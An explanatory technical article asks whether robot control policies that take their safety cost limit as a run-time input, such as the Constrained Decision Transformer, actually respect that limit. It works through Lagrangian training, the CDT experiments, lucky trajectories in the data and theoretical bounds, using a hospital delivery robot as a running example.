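# Can a safety requirement be trusted when it is only a conditioning input?

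## What does it mean to give a policy its safety limit as an input?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from trials, or from records of earlier trials, guided by a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, called the cost, which counts undesirable events, and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward while keeping the cost under a limit. In most methods, the engineer picks the limit before training and it is built into the finished program. In a smaller family of methods, the operator enters the limit when the program runs, and the same trained program should act cautiously under a strict limit and more freely under a loose one.

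A robot delivers parcels inside a hospital. Its shortest route crosses a restricted zone, where the operator permits it to spend ten seconds per delivery. The robot's *state* is the information its controller works from at a given moment, such as position, speed and nearby obstacles. An *action* is a command to the motors. The *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action or into a probability for each possible action. One delivery, from depot to door, is an *episode*. The robot receives some *reward* each second for progress towards the door, and a *cost* of 1 for each second inside the zone. An episode's *return* is the sum of its rewards, and its cost is the sum of its costs, which here is the number of seconds spent in the zone. The *cost limit*, written κ, is therefore 10.

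The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, possibly with some chance involved, and not on how the robot got there. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the best-known policy that takes a cost limit as input, pose a problem that comes, in slightly shorter notation, to this:

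$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \text{ over all policies } \pi \text{ with } J_C(\pi) \le \kappa ,$$

where J_R(π) is the expected return of the policy π and J_C(π) its expected cost, each an average over all the episodes τ that the policy might produce. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same definition. It is weaker than it looks: a forty-second stay in the zone is perfectly acceptable under this constraint if enough other deliveries avoid the zone altogether.

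*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common versions, including stricter ones such as limits that apply at every time step and limits on total cost that must hold with probability one. The survey attributes the popularity of the average version partly to convenience. An expected cost has the same mathematical form as an expected return, so an algorithm can combine the two in a weighted sum.

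### Fixing the limit during training

That weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the standard way of imposing κ is to train against the combined objective

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - \kappa\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 ,$$

with J_R and J_C as above. The multiplier works as a price, the amount of return that one more second in the zone has to bring in to be worth it. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, then measures the cost and adjusts the price. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the adjustment as

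$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - \kappa),\ 0\bigr),$$

with η a step size. If the robot averages 14 seconds in the zone and η is 0.05, the price rises by 0.2. If it averages 6 seconds, the price falls by 0.2, though never below zero. *SGPC* (2026) describes the same alternation as the basis of a whole series of algorithms.

Lagrangian methods do not guarantee that a policy will stay within its limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to a multiplier that oscillates and overshoots. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that with neural networks the method does not ensure even the average constraint. Their measurements support this. On a simulated navigation task with a limit of 25, two Lagrangian algorithms finished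 training with mean costs of 47 and 48. The method does provide feedback, though, because the penalty on cost grows when the policy exceeds the limit.

The drawback of that feedback is that it puts κ inside the update rule. Liu and colleagues argue that changing κ during training can make the multiplier unstable and derail learning, so a new limit means a new training run. They also describe a problem specific to offline data, where the algorithm has to estimate the policy's cost from episodes that other policies produced. Overestimating every return by the same amount does no harm, because the best policy still ranks first, but a cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so the size of the error matters. If the limit is ten seconds and the estimate is three seconds too low, the robot trains to an actual limit of thirteen while the log shows ten.

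### Supplying the limit at run time

Conditioning dispenses with the multiplier. It begins with a set of recorded episodes from some behaviour policy, written β, which may be a mixture of good, bad and random controllers. Once an episode is over, its return and cost are known, and the training program attaches them as labels to every step of that episode. A network then learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the recorded action from the state and the label. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave the approach its name, usually shortened to RCSL. With z for the label, the training loss is

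$$\hat L(\pi) = -\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t} \log \pi\bigl(a_t \mid s_t, z(\tau)\bigr).$$

They took z to be the return alone. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the mathematics also holds when z is a pair of return and cost. At run time, the operator supplies the desired pair in place of the label. After each step, the controller subtracts the reward received and the cost incurred, so the inputs are always the remaining targets, called the return-to-go and the cost-to-go. For example, a robot that starts with a limit of ten seconds and uses three has seven left.

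With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, Bayes' rule gives the policy that this training produces:

$$\pi(a \mid s, z) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(z \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(z \mid s)} .$$

The conditioned policy is a reweighted version of the behaviour policy. An action becomes more likely if, in the recorded data, the requested outcome followed it more often than average for that state.

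Suppose 1,000 recorded deliveries pass the same junction. In 800 of them the robot went through the middle of the zone and in 200 along its edge. Of the 800, one in ten ended with a cost of exactly ten seconds, which makes 80 deliveries; of the 200, six in ten did, which makes 120. Ten-second deliveries are therefore 200 in 1,000. For a request of ten seconds the formula gives the middle route a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4 and the edge route 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.6. The old controllers mostly drove through the middle, and the conditioned policy mostly keeps to the edge. (The return is left out here to keep the sums short.)

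Neither the loss nor the formula compares a cost with a limit. This kind of training uses an episode with 300 seconds in the zone as a valid example of how to spend 300 seconds there, not as a mistake to correct. The number κ works as a query to the record of past behaviour. If the robot then spends ten seconds in the zone, it is because actions that preceded ten-second episodes before tend to lead to them again, which is doubtful wherever the earlier outcome depended heavily on luck. If the record holds no episode with the requested outcome, the formula is undefined because its denominator is zero, and the network's output is extrapolation.

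The lack of a penalty for exceeding the safety budget distinguishes a conditioned policy more than the input does. *Saute RL* (2022) also adds the unspent budget to the state, but in the version that Tetteh and Fleming implemented, a penalty replaces the task reward on every step after the budget has run out, so training discourages exceeding it.

### Where the idea came from

The approach dates from 2019, when Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* proposed giving a program the desired reward as a command instead of having it predict reward. In the original proposal, the command could also be a vector with entries for quantities to keep low, including time, energy and pain. One of his examples, for a robot that needs to reach its charger, is "small desirable pain, small desirable time". He also described how to train on requests for *more than* a given amount.

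The companion paper by Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a working algorithm. They start with the junction calculation above, which takes all recorded stretches of behaviour that begin in a given state, last a given time and earn a given total, and counts the fraction that began with a given action. Most queries match no recorded stretch, so a neural network replaces the count. In a simulated moon-landing task, they varied the requested return, averaged 100 episodes at each setting, and found a correlation of about 0.98 between requested and obtained returns.

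Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) independently developed nearly the same method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They argued that a mediocre episode, though a poor example of how to get the best result, is a perfect example of how to get that mediocre result, so every episode is useful for training. They acknowledged that their method still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

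Two years later, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to offline data, using the network architecture of the GPT language models. The model reads the last several steps of an episode, each as a return-to-go, a state and an action, and predicts the next action. Requested and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task tested, and nearly identical on some, including the video game Pong and two simulated walking tasks. Others soon added inputs other than returns; *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists demonstrations and future states among them. The Constrained Decision Transformer added the requested cost in 2023.

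These early correlations are real evidence that such networks respond to the number they receive, but weaker evidence that they are safe. A policy that overshoots every request by a fifth has a correlation of exactly 1. That overshoot is harmless when the request is for return, but when it is for cost, every episode is a violation. The moon-landing figures are also averages over episodes, and Srivastava and colleagues warned that where chance plays a part, a recorded episode shows only that its actions *can* fulfil the command.

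### Three meanings of "trusted"

An operator who enters "ten seconds" and wants to rely on it might want any of the following.

*Matching* means that the realised cost is close to the requested one over the whole range of requests. Conditioning aims for this, and Wachi and colleagues state it as the ideal for the Constrained Decision Transformer, but they then show trained policies whose realised costs fall both above and below the requested ones.

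*Average compliance* means that the mean cost over many episodes is at most κ. This is the condition in the constrained Markov decision process, and a policy whose mean cost is well below κ still satisfies it.

*Per-episode compliance* means that any single episode stays within κ with high probability, or P(C ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − δ for some small tolerated δ. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below what its battery holds until it reaches a charger. A car that meets this limit only on average could still run out of charge on some trips.

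The table applies the three to invented robots, each with a ten-second limit and 100 deliveries. For per-episode compliance, δ is 5 per cent.

| Seconds in the zone | Mean | Matching | Average compliance | Per-episode compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every delivery | 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 in every delivery | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 11 in every delivery | 11 | within a second | no | no |
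| 0 in half, 20 in half | 10 | only on average | yes | no |
| 0 in 96, 400 in 4 | 16 | no | no | yes |

The robot that always takes eleven seconds shows why matching is an awkward safety standard. Matching treats one second over the limit the same as one second under, and a policy whose costs centre on the requested limit will exceed it about half the time. The last row shows a less familiar case, in which a robot rarely enters the zone but gets stuck there when it does. That robot can meet a 95 per cent standard and still exceed the limit on average.

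The opposite failure, a good average despite some very bad episodes, also occurs in practice. Tetteh and Fleming illustrate it with a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. One algorithm they tested, constrained policy optimisation, keeps each training update close to the previous policy. On the navigation task mentioned above, it had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. It had also nearly stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9, while three other methods reached about 25. These policies were trained conventionally, with the limit fixed in advance, so the gap between the average and the single episode is not unique to conditioning.

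A limit on the average can be made to cover single episodes, but only by tightening it a great deal. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance of exceeding κ is at most the mean cost divided by κ. To guarantee 95 per cent per-episode compliance from this bound alone, the robot would have to average half a second in the zone instead of ten. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related approach. It keeps the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode below δ, which ensures that the probability of any unsafe step is also below δ. This is safe but conservative, because a policy could meet the probability requirement and still fail the stricter limit on the average.

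The phrase "with high probability" also needs care, because the probability is often over something other than episodes. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, and it guarantees only that *expected* cost stays within the limit. For the robot, this would mean near-certainty that training produced a policy whose average cost is within the limit, but no guarantee about a particular delivery, such as tomorrow's first.

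The amount of testing needed differs too. A few dozen deliveries may pin down the mean if costs vary little. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one delivery in twenty exceeds the limit takes 59 deliveries in a row without a violation, and for one in a hundred it takes 299. When a policy takes κ as an input, each limit the operator might enter is in effect a different policy, so a clean record at a limit of ten seconds is not by itself evidence that the policy will meet a limit of five.

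## How does the Constrained Decision Transformer work, and what was claimed for it?

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) adds the requested cost to the input of Decision Transformer. The network receives the last ten steps of the episode, each with a cost-to-go as well as the usual return-to-go, state and action. In Liu and colleagues' example, a return-to-go of 80 and a cost-to-go of 10 mean that the operator expects 80 more reward for at most 10 more cost. The operator thus reads the cost-to-go as an upper limit, but in a recorded episode it is the exact cost that followed.

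The network is small, with three layers and eight attention heads. The test episodes last between 100 and 300 steps, so a ten-step window covers between a thirtieth and a tenth of an episode. Anything the robot did earlier reaches the network only through the two remaining targets. The network therefore cannot distinguish a robot that began with a limit of ten seconds and used seven of them before the window from one that began with a limit of three and has used none.

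### The action and the loss

For continuous commands, such as motor forces, Decision Transformer outputs a single action. CDT outputs a mean and a spread, and draws the action at random from the corresponding normal (Gaussian) distribution:

$$a_t \sim \mathcal N\bigl(\mu_\theta(o_t),\ \Sigma_\theta(o_t)\bigr),$$

where o_t is the ten-step input and θ stands for the network's weights. Training minimises

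$$\mathbb E\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) \;-\; \alpha\, H\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\bigr)\bigr]$$

over the recorded steps. The first term is the likelihood loss from the previous section. H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the distribution spreads, and α ≥ 0 is its weight. (Liu and colleagues call this weight λ, a letter already in use here for the multiplier.)

For a single motor command with mean squared prediction error e², the entropy term raises the variance that minimises the loss from e² to e²/(1 − α), for α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.1, the policy acts with a variance about 11 per cent larger than the errors alone would justify. This guards mildly against overconfidence but is unrelated to cost.

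Liu and colleagues defend the random output with an example. In some state, the data contain two actions with zero cost and rewards of 1 and 2. A third action, absent from the data, has a reward of 3 and a cost of 10. A network that extrapolates from the rising rewards may wrongly rate the third action as both the best and safe. A deterministic policy then takes it every time, at a cost of 10. A policy that picks actions in proportion to their rewards takes it half the time, at an expected cost of 5.

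They offer this as a conjecture, and it is fairly weak. An expected cost of 5 in this example still means a cost of 10 on half of visits on average. When the network's best guess is a safe action, the same randomness can make the robot take a different one. CDT's distribution is also a single bell curve centred on the best guess, so if that guess is badly wrong, most sampled actions will be close to the wrong one. The experiments support the Gaussian output more strongly than the example does.

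### Three steps of the countdown

At run time, the countdown starts from the requested return R₁ and the requested cost C₁, which is the limit κ. With r_t and c_t for the reward and cost of step t, it is

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t, \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t .$$

*CORMA* (2026), which proposes a successor to CDT, still describes the same loop for what it calls traditional CDT. Here is the loop for the hospital robot, which acts once a second, with a request of 80 and 10. The rewards are invented.

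| Step | Return-to-go | Cost-to-go | What happens | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | drives towards the zone | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 10 | enters the zone | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 78.6 | 9 | continues through the zone | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 77.8 | 8 | | | |

At step 4 the network predicts an action for a request of 77.8 and 8. The countdown is a form of feedback, since a robot that uses up its seconds quickly soon gives the network a smaller remaining cost. But the feedback only changes the request, so the robot becomes more careful only if the recorded robots behaved carefully when they had little cost still to come.

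The feedback is least dependable once the limit is broken. After ten seconds in the zone the cost-to-go is 0, and after an eleventh it is −1. Costs are never negative, so no training example has a negative cost-to-go, but the published procedure keeps subtracting past zero. The network is then extrapolating on the input that should make it leave the zone.

The return target can also conflict with the cost limit. A robot that has fallen behind schedule still has a high return-to-go, and it may have a low cost-to-go as well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when the two targets conflict, it is hard to predict whether the policy will achieve the return and exceed the cost limit, or stay within the limit and earn less. The loss does not prioritize cost over return. To address this, they add copies of good, safe episodes to the data, relabeled with return and cost targets that no recorded episode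 met.

The loop also needs the reward and cost after every step, a requirement that the CDT paper lists among the method's limitations. If the hospital learns about time in the zone only from a log it collects at the end of the day, the robot's cost-to-go stays at 10 for the whole delivery, no matter how long the robot spends in the zone.

### The case against the multiplier

The argument for CDT is that it avoids the two weaknesses of Lagrangian training described in the previous section: a new limit requires a new training run, and a biased cost estimate distorts the multiplier. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the second point and attributes the bias to gaps in the data. CDT has no multiplier, and its labels are sums of recorded costs, so training does not need to estimate a new policy's costs. Liu and colleagues therefore present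 it as the first successful method for offline data with "zero-shot adaptation to different safety requirements after training".

Their experiments support the point about bias. Four existing methods, trained for a fixed limit of 10, had average costs of 1.20 to 2.96 times that limit over five tasks. One of them, constraints penalised Q-learning, had no cost on one task and 9.67 times the limit on another. One would expect errors in both directions if the cost estimates were unreliable.

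The point about retraining is mostly about convenience, and it is also slightly at odds with how Liu and colleagues made their datasets. They ran the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues and raised its cost threshold during a single run, from 5 to 80 on most tasks, so a multiplier can adjust to a changing limit. But that training was online, so the algorithm could measure its real cost after each change, which an offline algorithm cannot do.

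CDT does not fully remove the estimation problem either. A Lagrangian method at least produces a cost estimate that an engineer can inspect. With CDT, the loss can fall steadily while the engineer still has to run trials to learn what costs the policy will incur at run time.

### Five robot tasks

The main test used a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the *Run* tasks, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and each step on which it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. In the *Circle* tasks, it earns reward for moving in a circle, but the permitted region is narrower than the circle, so part of the most rewarding path is forbidden. The cost limit was 10 in every task.

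Each figure below is a mean over 20 episodes from each of three training runs with different random seeds. Costs are normalised so that anything above 1 is a violation. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the worst recorded episode and 100 is the best.

| Method | Ant-Run | Car-Circle | Car-Run | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run | Mean cost | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 83.0 |
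| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 1.32 | 2.14 | 11.83 | 2.38 | 4.43 | 4.42 | 86.4 |
| CDT without relabelling | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.35 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 85.0 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 1.42 | 1.43 | 17.53 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 4.55 | 86.0 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 82.5 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.0 |
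| Imitation of all episodes | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 2.81 | 0.28 | 1.03 | 78.8 |

CDT kept its average cost under the limit on all five tasks. The only other method in the comparison that did so was imitation of safe episodes, which earned 12 points less return and needs retraining for each new limit.

The second row is the important one for judging whether a limit can be trusted because the policy takes it as an input. It shows an ordinary Decision Transformer with an extra token (one item in the input sequence) for the requested cost. This model receives the same kinds of input as CDT, but it broke the limit on every task. It even did much worse than a policy that imitates all the data and takes no request. On Car-Run, plain imitation had almost no cost, while the model with the cost token incurred about 118 violations in 200 steps after a request for 10. Its return there was higher than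 that of any recorded episode, so a likely explanation is that the request for a high return outweighed the request for a low cost.

The token alone did not make the model safe. That took both relabelling and the Gaussian output. Assuming the plain model is CDT with neither change, adding only the Gaussian output lowers the average cost from 4.42 to 1.54, while adding only relabelling leaves it about the same, at 4.55.

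Car-Run distorts those averages, because the deterministic version was in violation for about 175 of its 200 steps there. Over the other four tasks, the plain model averages 2.57, the version with only the Gaussian output 1.45, the version with only relabelling 1.30, and full CDT 0.79. Without Car-Run, then, the two changes help about equally. The deterministic version probably also trained on a different loss, since a policy without a probability distribution has no likelihood to maximise and Decision Transformer uses squared error. Some of the gain from the Gaussian output may therefore come from the loss rather than from acting at random. The entropy term made little difference.

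*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports similar violations in Decision Transformers with a simple cost token and attributes them to likelihood training. This training teaches the model to match both the target return and the target cost, but the operator wants the return as high as possible and the cost only kept under a limit.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the episodes that had high returns but exceeded the cost limit from the Ant-Run and Drone-Run datasets. The average normalised cost of an ordinary Decision Transformer, which has no cost input, then fell from 3.58 to 0.97, while its return hardly changed. A policy can therefore appear to obey a cost limit only because the highest-return behaviour in the dataset happens to be safe, and a test on such data would not show whether the cost input works.

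All these costs are averages. A mean of 0.88 on Drone-Circle is 8.8 violations per episode, so individual episodes could have had twelve or fifteen. Liu and colleagues say that CDT still struggles to achieve zero violations and lacks rigorous theoretical guarantees of safety.

### Does the cost follow the request?

A single limit of 10 cannot test adaptation, so Liu and colleagues also held the requested return fixed and varied the requested cost, again with 20 episodes for each of three seeds. Within the range of costs in the data, CDT's average cost was strongly correlated with the requested cost and stayed below it. This is the paper's best evidence for the zero-shot claim. In the previous section's terms, it shows average compliance over a range of limits on five tasks, but not matching.

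The comparison policy in this test was a much simpler one that learned by imitation and received only the current state and the requested cost for the whole episode, with no history or countdown. It also adapted somewhat to requested costs within the data's range, so some of the response to the input comes from the data and labels and does not need a transformer.

The data suited the test unusually well because the threshold had risen gradually during collection, so the episodes covered costs from very low to very high. Liu and colleagues then divided the plane of cost and return into a grid and kept a fixed number of episodes from each cell, which thinned out the crowded regions. As a result, there were examples of almost any cost a user might request within the range. A hospital's own logs would cover the range less evenly. If the robots nearly always spent between 20 and 30 seconds in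 the zone, a request for ten seconds could lie within the recorded range and still have only a handful of deliveries to support it.

### Episodes that nobody can repeat

To describe what a dataset has to offer at a given limit, Liu and colleagues use its Pareto frontier, the best return of any recorded episode whose cost was within κ:

$$\mathrm{PF}(\kappa) = \max_{\tau}\ R(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\tau) \le \kappa .$$

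They treat this as a lower bound on the best return that a policy under the limit κ can earn. That is reasonable if some policy can repeat the episode on the frontier, which they assume. They describe the dataset as "clean" and "reproducible", meaning that a policy can reliably reproduce any trajectory in it. They leave noisy data from highly random environments outside the paper's scope.

This is a strong assumption for a hospital. Suppose a controller always takes the same route, and spends 5 seconds in the zone when the way is clear and 25 when a trolley blocks it. Each happens half the time. The quick deliveries also earn more reward, so they make up the frontier for a limit of ten seconds. A robot that copies their actions perfectly will average 15 seconds. Relabelling makes this worse, because it selects the most rewarding episodes within the limit and uses them as examples for many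 other requests.

Liu and colleagues warn that real datasets may contain "lucky" trajectories, which have high return and low cost despite a poor policy, and that these can disrupt relabelling. They implemented two defences. The first links an impossible request to an episode drawn from the neighbourhood of the frontier, instead of always using the frontier episode itself. The second is a density filter, which discards episodes from sparsely filled cells of the grid of cost and return.

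To test both, they falsely labelled between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the high-cost episodes in the Drone-Run data as low-cost and high-reward. On clean data, CDT's normalised cost on this task was 0.58. With sampling from the neighbourhood, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.86 and never exceeded the limit. With the density filter, it was 0.99 at 1 per cent false labels and 1.32 at 2 per cent. Several costs were lower with corrupted data than with clean data, which suggests that chance variation between runs is about as large as the effect being studied. The filter also removed some normal episodes.

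Putting false labels on one episode in fifty is also a rather mild way to simulate luck. In the trolley example, the quick deliveries make up half of the data. For highly random environments, Liu and colleagues also suggest estimating how probable each recorded transition was and discarding the least probable episodes. That filter would keep all the quick deliveries because they are common, and it might well remove a route that is safe and repeatable but seldom used. Liu and colleagues concede that relabelling may still fail on extremely noisy data.

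In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the same group (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) later published more than 75,000 episodes from 38 tasks, along with a tool that introduces this kind of corruption by relabeling high-cost episodes as low-cost. They rank sensitivity to these outliers last among four criteria for judging an algorithm, and their benchmark concentrates on the first two, safety and return.

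Reproducibility also requires the run-time environment to resemble the recorded one. *Safe-CDT*, a proposal for moving a trained CDT between environments, reports that fixed return and cost targets become brittle when the dynamics change, and that violations follow. For example, new floor polish that lengthens the robot's braking distance would change the result of a ten-second request, even if every recorded delivery had been perfectly repeatable on the old floor.

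## Under what conditions does a requested value come true?

If every command in a hospital always had the same effect, a robot trained on unlimited records could reproduce any outcome in those records. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved this in 2022 and also bounded the shortfall when a command's effect sometimes varies. Their theorem covers only return. A 2026 extension to cost bounds the error in the wrong direction for safety, but its proof can be adapted to bound it in the right direction.

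### The theorem

The theorem describes the ideal conditioned policy, the one that Bayes' rule gives with unlimited data. It doesn't cover errors made by the neural network, which are discussed later. An episode has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the return is between 0 and H. The theorem has three assumptions.

*Coverage* requires the behaviour policy to obtain exactly the requested return with probability at least α from every starting state. (In the previous section, α was a weight in CDT's loss.) If 100 of 1,000 recorded episodes have the requested return, α is about 0.1.

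One condition is near-determinism, which means each action in each state has one normal reward and one normal next state, and the chance of any other outcome is at most ε per step. The starting state can be arbitrarily random.

*Consistent targets.* After each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received, as in the countdown that Decision Transformer and CDT use.

With z for the requested return and π_z for the conditioned policy, the shortfall then satisfies

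$$\mathbb E[z] - J_R(\pi_z) \;\le\; \varepsilon\Bigl(\frac1\alpha + 2\Bigr)H^2 .$$

One factor of H is there because a deviation can happen at any of H steps, and the other because a single deviation can change the return by as much as H. The 1/α is there because accidents can make up a larger share of the examples when the requested return is rarer. If 10% of recorded episodes had the requested return, and 1% of all episodes had it only because something unusual happened, then a tenth of the examples for that request are accidents. A policy that copies the actions in those accidental examples will usually get a different return.

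If ε is zero, the shortfall is zero for any positive α. Otherwise the bound grows quickly. The table lists the bound for 100-step episodes, where any value of 100 or more is uninformative because the return cannot be off by more than 100.

| Coverage α | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 1,020 | 102 | 10.2 |

With an ε of 0.001, at least nine in ten episodes pass without any deviation. Yet at a coverage of 0.1, the bound on the shortfall is 120, which is too large to guarantee anything. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 at that coverage would require the robot to deviate at most once in 120,000 steps, or about once in 1,200 deliveries.

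Related work also identifies near-determinism as a condition. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) disproves convergence to the best policy for a wide class of stochastic environments. Its counterexamples are small and finite, and they exclude network error and limited data, so neither explains the failure. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl and Szehr, 2025) proves that behaviour is near-optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. It also proves that behaviour changes continuously there, so a tiny amount of chance does not make performance drop suddenly.

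### Why the proof works

Take the case without deviations first. At each step the conditioned policy multiplies the old controller's action probability by a ratio: the chance of hitting the target after this action, divided by the chance of hitting it from this state. In a deterministic world, the chance after the action equals the chance from the next state. Over a whole episode, each numerator therefore cancels the next denominator, which leaves

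$$P_{\pi_z}(a_1,\dots,a_H \mid s_1) = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\beta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\cdot\;\frac{\mathbb 1[\text{the episode hits } z]}{P_\beta(z\mid s_1)} .$$

Any sequence of actions that misses the target has probability zero. The policy reproduces the recorded episodes that hit the target, in their original proportions. The cancellation requires consistent targets, because otherwise the probabilities in one numerator and the next denominator refer to different outcomes.

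Deviations can spoil this in two ways. One may happen while the policy is running, which has a probability of at most εH. Or the policy may pick actions that hit the target in the records only by accident, which has a probability of at most εH/α. Adding the two gives

$$P(\text{realised} \ne \text{requested}) \;\le\; \varepsilon H\Bigl(\frac1\alpha+1\Bigr).$$

Multiplying by H, the largest possible error, gives the theorem with a slightly better constant. Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not state this intermediate inequality, and their proof is a little loose here. It adds an allowance for deviations to the probability of every action sequence, but counts the allowance only once when summing over the sequences. Tracking the total probability of deviating at each step fixes this.

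The intermediate inequality is more useful for safety than the theorem because it covers single episodes as well as averages, and limits overshoot as well as shortfall. With 100 steps, a coverage of 0.1 and an ε of 0.00001, at most 1.1 per cent of episodes miss the request in either direction. For the guarantee to cover 95 per cent of episodes, there could be at most one deviation in 22,000 steps.

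### Three one-step examples

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use three tiny problems to show that the bound cannot be much improved. Each episode has one step, and ε is 0.01 here.

In the simplest problem there is only one action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. A policy asked for a reward of 1 will average only 0.01, even though the records include rewards of 1. There is no other policy to choose, so the shortfall comes from an unrealistic request.

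If there is also a safe action that always pays 0.99, and the old policy chose each action half the time, a policy asked for 1 will play the lottery every time, because only the lottery has ever paid exactly 1. It will average 0.01 instead of the 0.99 it could have had. In this case the operator can fix the problem by asking for 0.99, which only the safe action has produced.

In the last problem, no request works. In a hospital version, a delivery earns a reward of 1 if it is clean, meaning that it stays out of the restricted zone. Deliveries through the good corridor are clean 99 times in 100, and deliveries through the bad corridor are clean once in 100. The old controllers took the good corridor on only 1 per cent of deliveries. Out of 10,000 deliveries, 100 used the good corridor and 9,900 used the bad one, and each corridor produced 99 clean deliveries. A robot asked for a clean delivery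 therefore in effect picks either corridor with equal probability, and half its deliveries enter the zone. A policy that always took the good corridor would enter it once in 100 deliveries. The only other outcome in the records is a delivery that enters the zone, and asking for that sends the robot down the bad corridor almost every time.

| Problem | Requested | Realised | Best possible | Shortfall | Bound |
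|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Lottery or a sure 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.02 |
| Two corridors | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The corridor example is the most worrying for safety because the request is modest, both corridors are in the data, and more data of the same kind would not help. The next section examines this confusion of luck with control, using a gambling example and a theorem on which targets avoid it.

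### What limited data adds

A network trained on a finite dataset only approximates the ideal policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' second theorem bounds the return lost in the approximation. With π̂_z for the learned policy,

$$J_R(\pi_z) - J_R(\hat\pi_z) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L(\hat\pi)} .$$

L is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal and the learned action probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. C is the largest factor by which the ideal policy visits any state more often than the behaviour policy did. The coverage assumption also becomes stronger, because the remaining target must now have probability at least α from every state along the way, not only from the start.

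With 100 steps, a coverage of 0.1 and the most favourable C, which is 1, the theorem guarantees a loss of return of at most 1 only if L is below 5 × 10⁻¹¹. No real network comes near that, so the theorem is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for certifying a policy.

The theorem also shows that with N recorded episodes, the error from limited data shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. This rate may be pessimistic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not know whether it is the best possible, and Wachi and colleagues found an error of order N^(−1/2) for very large datasets, under additional assumptions about the network. In their analysis, the error averages zero over possible datasets and, under suitable conditions, varies smoothly with the request. Chance in the data is therefore as likely to push the cost above the limit as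 below it, and a robot that overshoots a ten-second limit for this reason will probably overshoot an eleven-second limit too.

Limited coverage can keep a requested value from coming true even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example that begins with a choice between a good path, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a poor path, which gives 0.5. At each step, the old policy stayed on the good path with probability 0.1 and on the poor path with probability 0.5. Reaching a total reward of k takes k steps on the good path and 2k on the poor one, so the probabilities of reaching it are proportional to 0.1^k and 0.25^k. For a total of 3, the records contain almost sixteen times as many examples of the poor path as of the good one, so a policy asked for 3 usually takes the poor path.

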